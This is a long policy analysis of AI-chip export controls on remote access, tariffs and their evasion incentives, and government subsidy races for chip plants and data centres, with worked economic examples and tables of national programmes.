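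A company needs only 333 of the newer B200 chips to reach the threshold of 12 million TPP. A company with 758 H200s running all year at 35% of their peak speed would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which would take this company almost two and a half years. The threshold therefore rules out training a leading model at a single site without a licence. It does much less to stop a company from running a model it has already trained, because small data centres can handle different users' requests without being linked.

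The operator has to find out who its customers are. If a supplier can't get this information from a data centre, it has to assume that the data centre serves customers covered by the rule. The rule also covers customers that train or provide models on behalf of a Chinese company. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. According to the National Law Review, the rule applies to chips already installed abroad, so an operator that starts renting them to a Chinese company next year would need authorisation. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

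The second part of the rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where the exemption covers only transactions among preapproved organisations. The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its country ceilings and worldwide licence requirement.

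The new rule is looser than the Diffusion Rule about which countries can buy chips, but stricter about who uses them. India can now import as many chips as it can pay for, as long as its data centres don't rent too many to Chinese companies. The change suits a government that wants to sell American chips widely while holding down China's share. However, officials could check the old limit by adding up shipments, whereas the new one depends on thousands of operators knowing who their customers really are. That is difficult because ownership is hard to trace and a company founded in China can move its headquarters.

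BIS's authority to issue the rule is open to doubt. It had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over remote access, and WilmerHale's lawyers infer that it thought it needed such a law. Fedasiuk recalls that the department's lawyers concluded in the mid-2000s that the department had no such power. BIS also issued the rule without the usual notice and comment, and unusually announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed its drafting. A data-centre operator could cite all of this in a lawsuit. The requirement for new chips is probably easier to defend than the claim over chips that a foreign company already owns, because exporters have long needed licences that depend on what the buyer will do with the goods.

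Even if American courts upheld that claim, American officials can't inspect a data centre in Johor without Malaysia's help. Their main sanction is to refuse the operator any more chips. This threat is stronger than in most industries because the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, so a data centre that stops buying chips quickly falls behind. An operator whose best customers are Chinese might still accept being cut off, run for another year or two and then close.

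### Objections from Southeast Asia and China

Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg shortly before the announcement that the American measures would reduce demand for AI compute in Southeast Asia's existing and new data centres. He expected Malaysia to suffer most, with effects in Thailand and Indonesia too, according to 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. Malaysia's government is also moving towards tighter supervision. It is considering a law on data centres and their use of advanced chips, and its trade minister has said operators will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

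Whether Ong is right depends on how scarce compute is. If there are more buyers than chips, an operator in Johor that loses a Chinese tenant can rent the same machines to someone else, perhaps at a slightly lower price. The world's total compute doesn't change, but China's share of it falls, which is what the US government wants. If compute is plentiful, the machines sit idle and some planned data centres never get built. Investors who expected Chinese customers may have trouble finding others, because American and European companies have less reason to rent in Malaysia.

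The exemption for American companies gives the region a second reason to complain. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for chips that Amazon or Microsoft can bring to a neighbouring site as long as they file a monthly report. The American government trusts its own companies more and can punish them more easily. But the exemption favours American operators in five foreign markets, and local firms may see it as disguised trade policy.

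China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and promised to protect China's interests, while its commerce ministry warned of damage to trade rules and chip supply chains and hinted at retaliation, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*. Fedasiuk considers retaliation inconsistent with Beijing's claim that its laboratories neither smuggle chips nor depend on foreign compute. That goes too far, because a government can object to another country regulating a contract between a Chinese company and a Thai one even if it believes the contract hardly matters.

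American officials have reserved the right to respond to countries that tolerate evasion, including by restricting imports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore are also awaiting a decision on the proposed Section 301 tariffs, so a dispute over rented chips could raise tariffs on their furniture or machinery.

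### Remote access and import tariffs

Remote access weakens an import tariff more than it weakens an export control, because nothing about it is illegal or even unusual. How much of the tariff a company escapes depends on how much of its computing can move. Suppose that a quantity *m* of every unit of compute can go abroad at an extra cost *c*, while the rest has to stay at home and bear an effective tariff rate of *st*. If the company keeps to this mix, its average cost rises by:

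(1 − *m*) × *st* + *m* × *c*

If *m* is 60% and *c* is 5%, with full pass-through and an elasticity of 1, a 25% tariff with an effective rate of 15.6% raises the average cost by 9.2%, and the delay falls from 1.9 months to 1.2. Under a 100% tariff, the delay falls from 6.4 months to 3.2. A company that mostly trains models has a high *m* because training can be done almost anywhere. *m* is lower for a company that answers customers' questions in real time or handles medical records that have to stay in the country.

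President Trump threatened to close this route on 20 November. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told a press conference companies could build data centres in other countries, but "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them". He mentioned a project in Finland that he would not allow. He gave no rate or date and said he hadn't yet told his own officials.

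Trump may need Congress to tax American companies that build data centres overseas. As Bragg (2026) notes in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, Congress holds the power to tax, and Trump did not say whether he would ask for a law. Section 232, the legal basis for the chip tariff, concerns imports, and building a data centre in Finland brings no goods into the United States. The government could change the export rules to make it harder for American companies to get chips abroad, but that would be an export control and would raise no money.

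With the figures above, a tax of about 10% on the cost of a foreign data centre would cancel the advantage of building abroad under a 25% tariff, and a tax of about 55% would do so under a 100% tariff. Together, the tariff and the tax would leave American builders with no untaxed place to build, much as the 2018 washing machine tariff left manufacturers with none.

A tax only on American companies that build abroad would leave a gap, because a Finnish or Emirati company could build the data centre and rent it to them. To close the gap, the government would have to tax rented foreign compute itself. It would then need to know who uses which machines, which is the same information that the November rule requires operators to provide about their Chinese customers.

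The tax would also fall on data centres unrelated to avoiding tariffs. Ina Fried of Axios points out in Bragg's article that companies need machines in other countries for reliability and speed, and to comply with laws that require local data processing. Taxing those machines would raise American companies' costs in foreign markets and help their competitors there, including Chinese ones. Four days earlier, the administration had exempted American companies from the licence requirement in five countries, making it easier for them than for anyone else to build data centres in Malaysia or Brazil.

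### The incentive to evade a tariff and a ban

A buyer who faces a tariff can always pay it, so nobody will pay a smuggler more than the duty saved. A ban removes that limit, so a smuggler can charge whatever the chip is worth to the buyer, less the value of the next best option, such as a Huawei chip or a rented server abroad.

The rent in the Qingyang documents comes to about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimates is 350% above the American rate. That implies an American rent of about $450,000. A 25% tariff, by contrast, could raise the American rent by at most a quarter. This is one disputed contract, and the price may include a premium for a risky borrower or for services that the documents leave out.

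The condition for a profitable detour also applies to a ban, with the price gap replacing the tariff saving. Suppose a server costs $500,000 outside China and sells for $1 million inside it, which is plausible given that the bank lent about $940,000 per server in the Qingyang deal. Evading the ban yields $500,000, while evading a 25% tariff would yield $125,000. The detour costs about $13,500 in either case, at the 2.7% of the server's price estimated earlier.

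Breaking the export ban carries heavier penalties than customs fraud. American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, and a criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison. If getting caught means losing the $1 million sale and paying a $2 million fine, a trader profits on average only when the chance of getting caught is below 16%. The threshold for customs fraud on the same server is about 18%. The financial risks are therefore similar for a trader whom American courts can reach, but the threat of prison makes smuggling chips to China the less attractive offence.

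But a smuggler who earns four times as much per server can spend more on staying hidden. Each extra intermediary makes the goods harder to trace but takes a cut. A saving of $125,000 leaves little for each firm when several share it. The Qingyang servers passed through at least two unlikely owners and still left room for a profit.

A tariff and a ban also tempt different buyers to evade them. Most of the compute that a tariff would tax belongs to large American companies that can afford the duty and have much to lose in court. Under a ban, the buyers with the most to gain are large Chinese companies, which American courts can hardly reach and whose government does not regard the purchase as an offence under American law. Chinese officials have kept H200s out for their own reasons, so they could also stop smuggled chips, but they have no reason to do so on Washington's behalf.

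For a buyer who can get chips only from smugglers, a leaky ban works like a very high tariff, except that the smugglers keep the proceeds. Assuming an elasticity of 1, a Chinese laboratory that had to pay 4.5 times the American price for all its compute would have 22% of the compute it could otherwise afford, which would put it about 20 months behind. Hardly any laboratory is in that position, since most also have licensed chips, Chinese chips or older stock. A tariff on hardware would have to be about 560% to have the same effect on an American company, assuming that hardware is 62.4% of the cost of compute.

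Smuggling and renting are substitutes, so restricting one raises demand for the other. A Chinese company that can lawfully rent Blackwell chips in Thailand at close to the American price has little reason to pay a smuggler several times as much. If the November rule reduces that supply, the price of smuggled servers in China should rise, and more people will think smuggling is worth the risk. The price in the Qingyang contract was already very high in August, when renting abroad was still possible. Perhaps Moonshot, if it was the customer, couldn't find enough capacity abroad, or wanted its machines at home where no foreign government could switch them off. Rents in Qingyang over the next year would be a better test of the rule than the number of licences BIS refuses.

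## Theory and data on whether subsidies provoke more subsidies

Tariffs and export controls limit purchases of compute, while subsidies to chip plants increase the supply. A government that subsidises its own plants may also push others to do the same, starting a subsidy race. Economists have a well-known model of why two governments would both subsidise an industry even if both would be better off without subsidies, but it is much less clear whether one subsidy actually causes the next.

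### Two firms and two governments

Brander and Spencer (1984), in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, model two firms, each in a different country, that make the same product and sell all of it in a third country. Each government first announces a subsidy per unit. Each firm then decides how much to make, taking the other firm's output as given.

Suppose that the product is a chip and that the firms make *x* and *y* million of them. Each chip sells for 30 − *x* − *y* dollars more than it costs to make. With a subsidy of *s*₁ dollars a chip, the first firm's profit is *x* × (30 − *x* − *y* + *s*₁), which is highest when *x* = (30 + *s*₁ − *y*) ÷ 2. The second firm follows the same rule with its own subsidy, *s*₂. Solving the two equations together gives:

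*x* = (30 + 2*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ 3

Without subsidies, each firm makes 10 million chips, sells them for $10 above cost and earns $100 million. The table shows what each country gains, in millions of dollars, when its government pays either nothing or $6 a chip. The gain is the firm's profit minus the cost of the subsidy to taxpayers.

| | B pays nothing | B pays $6 a chip |
|---|---|---|
| A pays nothing | A 100, B 100 | A 64, B 112 |
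| A pays $6 a chip | A 112, B 64 | A 72, B 72 |

If only A subsidises, its firm raises output to 14 million chips, and B's firm cuts back to 8 million because the price has dropped. A's taxpayers spend $84 million, but the money goes to A's own firm, so it cancels out for the country. A gains because its firm now has a larger share of a market where the price is above cost. B gains by subsidising whatever A does: it earns $112 million instead of $100 million if A doesn't subsidise, and $72 million instead of $64 million if A does. Yet when both subsidise, each country earns $28 million less than if neither did.

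Buyers gain $88 million, because they get 24 million chips instead of 20 million and pay $4 less for each. The two exporting countries together lose $56 million. Brander and Spencer's finding that subsidies are wasteful therefore applies to the producing countries taken together, not to the world.

The model explains why both governments subsidise, but not why one subsidy would provoke another. A's best subsidy in this example is (30 − *s*₂) ÷ 4, or $7.50 if B pays nothing and $6 if B pays $6, so a subsidy from B makes A pay slightly less. A government would need some further reason to respond with a subsidy of its own, such as fear of losing the industry altogether. Suppose each firm must also spend $70 million on a plant. An unsubsidised firm with a subsidised rival would earn only $64 million before that cost, so it would not build. A government that had never wanted to subsidise might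 then do so to keep a domestic chip industry.

The result depends on several assumptions. Taxes discourage work and investment, so raising $84 million costs an economy more than $84 million. If the extra cost is above 14 cents per dollar, A loses by paying $6 a chip even when B pays nothing. Brander and Spencer warn about this cost and about firms using the argument to lobby for subsidies. They also note that a country has less reason to subsidise if several of its firms are in the industry, because they compete with each other abroad.

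The kind of competition matters too. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed soon afterwards that if firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, a country usually does best by taxing its exports, because when one firm raises its price, the other can too. Chipmakers must commit to plants years before they sell anything, so quantity competition seems to describe them reasonably well. Governments today rarely subsidise exports directly, but this matters little because Spencer and Brander (1983), in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, had already applied similar reasoning to research subsidies.

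The assumption that fits AI compute worst is that all the buyers live in a third country. The United States buys most of the world's AI compute and also wants to make the chips. Suppose the two producing countries buy all the chips themselves, half each. Counting the buyers' benefit, each country gains $200 million without subsidies and $216 million when both subsidise. The subsidy race then leaves both better off, provided that raising a dollar in tax costs the economy no more than 22 cents beyond the dollar itself.

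### Learning by doing and spillovers

Joint subsidies can also be worthwhile if firms learn things from making chips that other firms can use. When a plant starts making a new chip, most of its output is faulty, and the share of working chips rises as engineers adjust temperatures, timings and chemicals. When a firm decides how much to make, it considers what it will learn itself but not what other firms will learn from it, so it makes fewer chips than would be best for the world.

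In the example above, the race adds 4 million chips and costs each producing country $28 million. If firms in both countries learn from every chip, wherever it is made, both countries gain from the race as long as that learning is worth more than $7 a chip to each of them. If firms learn only from chips made in their own country, the threshold is $14 a chip, because each country's output rises by only 2 million.

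*Market Access and International Competition* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1986) is an early attempt to quantify learning in this industry. It simulates the market from 1978 to 1983 for 16K memory chips, the first chips that Japan exported on a large scale. In the model, six American and three Japanese firms choose how much capacity to build, and output then rises with experience. Costs fall by about 18% each time a firm's total output doubles, a rate based on an earlier study. Baldwin and Krugman chose the remaining parameters so that the model reproduced actual prices and market shares. American firms sold little in Japan, and the model could match this only with a hidden barrier equal to a 26% tariff.

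In the simulation without the barrier, no Japanese firm entered the market. A seventh American firm did, and the price fell from $1.47 to about $1.30 in the United States and $1.37 in Japan. A moderate barrier was therefore enough to give Japan an exporting industry, because without it Japanese firms lost sales at home and the experience that kept their costs down. Protection still left Japan worse off, since its buyers paid more for chips and its firms made almost no profit to make up for it. In another simulation, each country blocked the other's chips and both ended up worse off. Prices rose most in Japan, the smaller market.

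The simulation tests the effect of a closed home market, not of cash subsidies, which were modest in Japan at the time. With learning this strong, ordinary quantity competition would have left room for only about two profitable firms, so Baldwin and Krugman had to assume that firms competed much less fiercely. They suspect they may have overstated the advantage of large output, in which case protection mattered less than in the model.

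Later research supports that suspicion. Pinelopi Goldberg, Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane, Giulia Lo Forte and Jeff Thurk estimate in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024) that learning by doing exists in chipmaking but is smaller than people commonly believe, and that much of it crosses borders. They attribute this spread partly to fabless companies such as Nvidia, which carry knowledge from one manufacturer to another, and partly to foreign investment and licensing. They also find that China's subsidies, though large, are not exceptional for a market of its size.

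If they are right, a subsidy race is less harmful, because a government has less reason to fear that a rival's subsidy will wipe out its own industry, and the world has more to gain from subsidies wherever the plants are. But their model estimates are preliminary, and they left a simulation of the race itself to later work. They also stress that firms share knowledge deliberately and can stop. Export controls on chipmaking tools and know-how reduce the spillovers that would make joint subsidies worthwhile.

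### How often rivals match a subsidy

The best-known figures on matching come from *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2024). It covers measures that China, the European Union and the United States introduced between January 2021 and December 2023. When one of the three subsidised a product, another subsidised the same product within a year in 73.8% of cases on average. The table gives the figures for each pair, along with the share of cases in which the second government restricted imports of the product.

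| First subsidy | Second government | New subsidy within 12 months | New import curb within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | European Union | 93% | 68% |
| China | United States | 82% | 73% |
| European Union | China | 66% | 17% |
| European Union | United States | 72% | 46% |
| United States | China | 55% | 25% |
| United States | European Union | 74% | 61% |

These figures show how often one subsidy followed another, but not how often the second would have come anyway. A government that subsidises nearly everything will match almost any foreign subsidy by coincidence. The European Union's high figures may partly reflect this, since its 27 member states also give subsidies of their own. Large programmes also take years to design and pass, so a government that adopts one within a year of a rival's was probably working on it already.

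The timing of Chinese subsidies is weak evidence that China responds to American ones. China followed an American subsidy within six months in 37% of cases, within 12 months in 55% and within 24 months in 60%. If Chinese subsidies came at random, with a 37% chance in every half-year, the last two figures would be 60% and 84%. Chinese subsidies are therefore concentrated soon after American ones. But the same pattern would appear if China often subsidised some products and never subsidised others, or if the figures included measures from 2023, for which the data end too early to show a response two years later.

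Evenett and colleagues also ran what they describe as exploratory regressions on measures taken in 2023. Governments were more likely to act on a product if other governments had acted on it in 2022, and if their own firms already exported it successfully. A shock that hits every country at once, such as the 2021 chip shortage, could also produce the correlation between governments' actions.

Crises seem to set off many measures at once. Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively*, find that in the first two months of the war in the Middle East, governments attributed at least 305 measures to it, including export bans on energy and fertiliser. These governments were reacting to the war, not necessarily to each other.

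In a longer series, matching seems to have become more common. *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026) measures the share of the same three economies' subsidies from 2009 to 2024 that came within a year of a foreign subsidy for the same product. Between 2009 and 2016 the share was one-third to two-thirds, depending on the pair. Since 2020 it has often been above 60–80%. Martín Espejo sees this as a sign of escalation, and notes that it continued while public debt was rising in all three economies.

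But the number of industrial-policy measures he counts also rose, from about 1,100 a year before 2020 to nearly 1,900 in 2022–2024. Suppose that subsidies fell on products at random and half of them came within a year of a foreign one. If every government then subsidised 70% more often, the share would rise to about 70% even if no government was responding to another. Much of the increase could therefore come from the growth in the number of subsidies. The three economies have also come to favour the same goods. Martín Espejo (2026) found in a later briefing that they now direct most of their industrial subsidies to a narrow band of advanced and dual-use technologies, meaning those with both civilian and military uses.

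All these studies count the number of measures rather than the money involved, so a small grant is treated the same as a multibillion-dollar programme. They are strong evidence that governments subsidise the same products at about the same time, but much weaker evidence that one government's subsidy causes another's. A better test would compare products that a rival had just subsidised with similar products that it had not.

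### Subsidies that lead to tariffs, and tariffs that lead to subsidies

Tariffs can also be part of a subsidy race. One government subsidises plants, the plants export their surplus, and firms elsewhere lose sales. Those firms' government then taxes the imports. The exporters need new customers and ask for more help, while the firms protected by the tariff may still charge too much to sell abroad and ask for subsidies too.

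The figures on import curbs fit the first half of this account. The United States restricted imports of a product within a year of a Chinese subsidy in 73% of cases, although some of these may also be coincidences. Firm-level evidence is stronger. VoxChina's *Industrial Policy and Retaliatory Protection under the WTO* reports that an extra percentage point of subsidy raised a Chinese firm's revenue by 1.2% over five years. Without foreign antidumping and countervailing duties, the increase would have been 1.5%, so the duties cancelled a fifth to a quarter of the benefit.

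In theory, tariffs should discourage subsidies. Brander and Spencer add to their model a third government, which taxes imports of the subsidised product. In the simplest version, each extra dollar of tariff leads the exporting governments to cut their subsidies by about 20 cents, because the tariff leaves less profit to win. Tariffs would increase subsidies only if politics or economies of scale outweighed this effect.

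Rotunno, Ruta and Verma (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, use a model of world trade with economies of scale to estimate that the subsidies China introduced between 2015 and 2023 would by themselves raise its exports in strategic sectors by about 12% in the long run. American or European Union subsidies alone would raise their own exports in these sectors by about 2%. With every country's subsidies included, Chinese electronics exports rise by about 20%, and American and European ones fall by up to 7%. The American tariffs of 2025 partly offset these effects and work like a subsidy for the industries they protect, but American exports in strategic sectors fall further. An industry that sells more at home but less abroad has a reason to ask for more support and the political weight to get it.

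The Commerce Secretary's proposed offset programme could link tariffs directly to subsidies, because a higher chip tariff would make the relief worth more to companies that invest in American production.

The US Trade Representative's findings of November 2026 are a recent example of subsidies leading to tariffs. The agency listed semiconductors among the industries with excess capacity in China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan, according to The National Law Review. It defines structural excess capacity as capacity or production that government policy creates or sustains above what would exist "under market-oriented conditions". The practices it objects to include industrial planning and preferential lending.

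This definition does not require a surplus. A memory plant in South Korea could qualify even while its customers were waiting for chips, if it would not exist without government help. A subsidised plant in Arizona could qualify too. Nobody can observe how much capacity a market without subsidies would have, so any government can use the same reasoning against any other. The tariffs proposed for countries other than China would also put little direct pressure on chipmakers, because they exempt chips. The tariffs proposed for China do not exempt chips, but the United States already taxes Chinese chips at 50%.

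Christopher Gundermann of CSIS argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (2026) that the tariffs "will hurt, not help" American efforts to solve global excess capacity. Theory gives this view some support. A tariff shelters American plants without closing any foreign ones, so total capacity may well rise. The tariffs would also fall on Japan and the European Union, whose help the United States would need for a joint agreement on Chinese subsidies. Reagan's 1987 tariffs did get Japan to act, as American officials could point out, but Japan did so by restricting supply, which made memory chips more expensive for everyone.

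Governments have occasionally ended a subsidy race by agreement. European governments began backing the aircraft maker Airbus in 1970, and they and the United States went on to subsidise their manufacturers heavily. As Evenett and colleagues recount, the World Trade Organization eventually authorised retaliation worth $7.5 billion a year against Europe and $4 billion a year against the United States, after which the two sides agreed to scale back. Aircraft were an unusually easy case, with two large producers and a working court, whereas a chip agreement would need at least five or six governments, several of which regard chips as a matter of national security. Bown (2024) surveys industrial policy out of concern that its modern use threatens cooperation in the trading system.

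### What a race does to compute

In the example with two firms, the race raises output by 20%. If AI compute, which grows 2.5-fold a year, rose by the same 20%, the world would reach any given amount of compute about 2.4 months earlier. As with a constant tariff, this is a one-time shift.

The real effect through prices is probably much smaller, because manufacturing is a small part of what buyers pay. Nvidia's gross margin is 75%, so an accelerator costs about a quarter of its price to make. If subsidies cut that cost by 25% and Nvidia passed on the full saving, the accelerator would be about 6% cheaper. If chips make up 54% of a data centre's cost, the data centre would cost 3.4% less. With an elasticity of 1, compute would arrive two weeks earlier.

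Subsidies could do more when chips are scarce, since buyers will take whatever the new plants make. If subsidised plants raised the world's output of accelerators by 10%, compute would arrive about five weeks earlier. But accelerators need logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in fixed proportions, so subsidising one of them adds no compute if another is the bottleneck. Subsidies for ordinary chips, such as those in cars and washing machines, add no compute either.

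The extra compute would also spread more widely than the plants. Subsidised chips go to whoever pays the most for them, unless export controls prevent the sale, so taxpayers in one country pay for some of the compute in others. This is another reason governments with few domestic AI companies may prefer to subsidise data centres, which stay in the country.

Building similar plants in several countries raises production costs. If two firms split the output that one could have made and learn nothing from each other, each gets half the experience, and at Baldwin and Krugman's learning rate their costs are about 21% higher. Goldberg and her colleagues' estimates suggest a smaller increase, because firms learn less from experience than Baldwin and Krugman's rate implies and do learn from each other. The duplication is also partly insurance, since an earthquake or a blockade could stop production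 in Taiwan.

A subsidy race could delay the most advanced chips if the plants compete for the same machines and engineers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines for leading-edge chips, so TSMC can't use a machine that stands idle in a subsidised plant. If 5% of the machines went to plants that ran at half capacity, the world would lose 2.5% of its output, a delay of about ten days. If a fifth of them stood completely idle, the delay would be nearly three months. The larger risk is that engineers spend their time starting up duplicate plants instead of developing the next manufacturing process, which would slow growth itself. But subsidies also leave chipmakers with more money for research. In the example with two firms, each firm's profit rises from $100 million to $144 million when both governments pay.

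Rotunno and colleagues find that the subsidies of 2015–2023 lowered global welfare because they cost more than the gains from larger industries. That result covers whole sectors, of which accelerators are a small part, and the subsidy estimates leave out tax credits. The study is the closest available evidence on how much a subsidy race lowers welfare, but it doesn't show whether a race increases or reduces the world's AI compute.

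## Subsidies for chip plants and data centres since 2022

Governments announced most of today's chip subsidies between 2021 and 2024, after a chip shortage stopped car plants around the world. China had started in 2014. The table lists the main national programmes, with approximate dollar values.

| Economy | Programme and dates | Sum | Form of aid | Stage it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | $39 billion for plants and $11 billion for research, plus an uncapped tax credit | Grants, loans, a 35% investment tax credit, equity stakes since 2025 | Leading-edge logic, memory, some packaging |
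| China | "Big Fund" for chips, with rounds in 2014, 2019 and 2024 | About 690 billion yuan ($95 billion) | State equity, tax holidays, cheap loans | Fabrication, memory, chipmaking tools |
| European Union | European Chips Act, 2023–2030 | €43 billion ($46 billion), public and private | National aid that the European Commission approves, research funds | Mostly chips for cars and industry |
| Japan | AI and chip plan, 2024–2030 | More than ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) | Grants, state investment, loan guarantees | Leading-edge logic at Rapidus, older logic at TSMC's Kumamoto plant |
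| South Korea | Tax credits from 2023; loan package of 2024, enlarged in 2025 | ₩33 trillion ($23 billion), plus the credits | Tax credits of 20% for large firms, cheap loans | Memory, suppliers |
| Taiwan | Tax credits, 2023–2029 | No fixed sum | 25% credit on research, 5% on advanced equipment | Leading-edge logic |
| India | India Semiconductor Mission, from 2021 | ₹760 billion ($10 billion) | Up to half of a project's cost | Packaging and testing, older logic |

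The sums are not comparable, because the European figure includes private money that the Commission hopes to attract and the Japanese one includes guarantees that may never cost anything. Taiwan's programme looks the smallest, but it supports the company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips.

The tax credit is probably the largest part of the American programme. TSMC is considering a $22.6 billion plant in Texas, and a 35% credit on the full cost would be worth $7.9 billion. That is more than the $6.6 billion grant it received for its first three plants in Arizona (The Korea Times, *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push*, 2026). To qualify under the 2025 version of the law, a company must begin construction before the end of 2026, which may be one reason TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona phase on 4 December.

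The choice of Texas may also depend on a property-tax abatement, which TSMC has told state officials is decisive, according to The Korea Times. Companies seeking abatements have a reason to say this, and Texas's main abatement programme requires officials to find that the tax break is a compelling factor in the choice of site.

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted most of Intel's grant into a stake of about 10% in the company. It has also agreed to take about 4% of GlobalFoundries, an American contract manufacturer, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Shifts $955M in GlobalFoundries CHIPS Award*. New grants are much smaller than those of 2024. In October the government awarded up to $389 million to four firms, and Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) describes the work as research on power semiconductors, which convert and switch electric current.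 Data centres need these devices too, but they do not limit the supply of accelerators.

### Plants open, late and cancelled

TSMC's Arizona campus is the clearest example of a subsidised site adding production capacity used for AI chips. Its first plant has made chips in volume on a 4-nanometre process since late 2024, and the second is due to start in the second half of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The full plan is for ten fabrication plants, two packaging plants and a research centre, costing $265 billion.

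It is hard to say how much of this the subsidy caused. TSMC announced the first plant in 2020, two years before Congress approved the money, and it attributes the later expansions to strong demand from American customers. The threat of tariffs must also have contributed.

A single plant of this kind could supply a large share of the world's accelerators. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometre process, and about 60 of their large dies fit on a wafer. If 40 of the 60 work and the plant processes 20,000 wafers a month, as TSMC originally planned, it could make 9.6 million dies a year. At two dies per accelerator, that is 4.8 million accelerators, or 24 times the number of chips that xAI's Colossus held in March 2025. The plant also makes chips for Apple and others. Even so, extra subsidies for logic plants probably add little compute as long as packaging and memory are short.

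The United States is still short of advanced packaging capacity and of silicon interposers, the thin slabs that connect a logic die to its memory. TSMC has been sending Arizona dies back to Taiwan for advanced packaging because its own American packaging plants are not ready. Amkor, an American packaging company with a CHIPS grant, plans to open a packaging plant in Arizona in early 2028. GlobalFoundries will use part of its CHIPS award to make interposers, and the Commerce Department expects this to be the first American source of them.

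New memory plants in the United States will take at least as long. Micron expects the first wafers from its new plant in Idaho in mid-2027, and SK Hynix's packaging plant in Indiana will start mass production later. South Korea has moved faster because its firms were expanding existing sites. SK Hynix opened a new plant for high-bandwidth memory at Cheongju in late 2025, and expects to open the first plant of a much larger complex at Yongin in 2027.

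Intel has the worst record of the large recipients. It announced a campus in Ohio in 2022 and planned to make chips there by 2025, but now expects to start in 2030 or 2031. *CHIPS Act Funding Hits $1.5B Intel Ohio Milestone* (Mills, 2026) reports that the government released $1.5 billion in May 2026 after Intel finished the basement level of the first plant. That payment is hard to reconcile with the 2025 share deal, in which the government dropped most of Intel's construction milestones and paid out the rest of the grant, so the figure needs confirmation.

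Intel also gave up a €30 billion project at Magdeburg in Germany, which would have been the largest in the European programme. The German government had promised €9.9 billion for it. James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, notes that Intel cancelled plants in three countries and then ran out of capacity. A subsidy can pay part of the cost of a plant, but the company can still misjudge demand three years ahead.

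Without the Magdeburg plant, the European Union is unlikely to make leading-edge chips anywhere except Intel's existing plant in Ireland. It aims to reach 20% of world chip production by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission's own forecast was 11.7%. The largest surviving new project, a TSMC joint venture in Dresden with €5 billion in aid, will make chips for cars and industry from late 2027.

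TSMC's first plant at Kumamoto in Japan makes similar chips and opened on time in 2024. Japan is taking a larger risk on Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027. The government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion before Rapidus showed working prototype transistors in 2025. Going from a prototype to good yields is the hardest part, and Rapidus has never mass-produced anything.

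India had approved ten chip projects by August 2025, most of them for packaging and testing. Micron's memory assembly plant in Gujarat, the first large one, opened in early 2026. India's first big fabrication plant, also in Gujarat, will make chips of 28 nanometres and older. None of these projects will supply accelerators soon. The Indian government's separate AI programme does more to spread compute, because it rents more than 38,000 accelerators to researchers and startups at a subsidised price of about ₹65 (under a dollar) an hour.

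### Tariff relief in the US–Taiwan deal

On 15 January 2026, the day after President Trump signed the chip tariff, the United States and Taiwan agreed a trade and investment deal. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, the deal commits Taiwanese companies to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government to provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment.

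The first commitment is closer to a forecast of company investment than to a payment. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chun, has said that companies plan the investments themselves and the economics ministry only adds them up, according to udn's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*. TSMC alone plans to spend more than $250 billion, though it had pledged much of that before the deal.

A credit guarantee is a promise to repay a lender if the borrower can't. If firms borrowed the full $250 billion and defaulted on 2% of it, and lenders recovered half the bad loans, the guarantees would cost Taiwan's taxpayers $2.5 billion. The benefit to firms could be much larger, since a guarantee that cut their interest rate by one percentage point would save them $2.5 billion a year. In effect, Taiwan's government is subsidising plants in the United States. Japan is doing the same on a smaller scale, with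 up to $21 billion for two GlobalFoundries plants in New York, the first of which should open in 2029.

In return, Taiwanese companies that build in the United States get the duty-free allowance of 2.5 times their planned American capacity during construction and 1.5 times afterwards. They would pay at most 15% in total duties on imports above the allowance. Suppose a company builds an American plant for 240,000 wafers a year, each wafer is worth $20,000 and the government sets a general chip tariff of 25%.

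| | Duty-free wafers a year | Duty saved a year |
|---|---|---|
| During construction | 600,000 | $1.8 billion |
| After completion | 360,000 | $1.08 billion |

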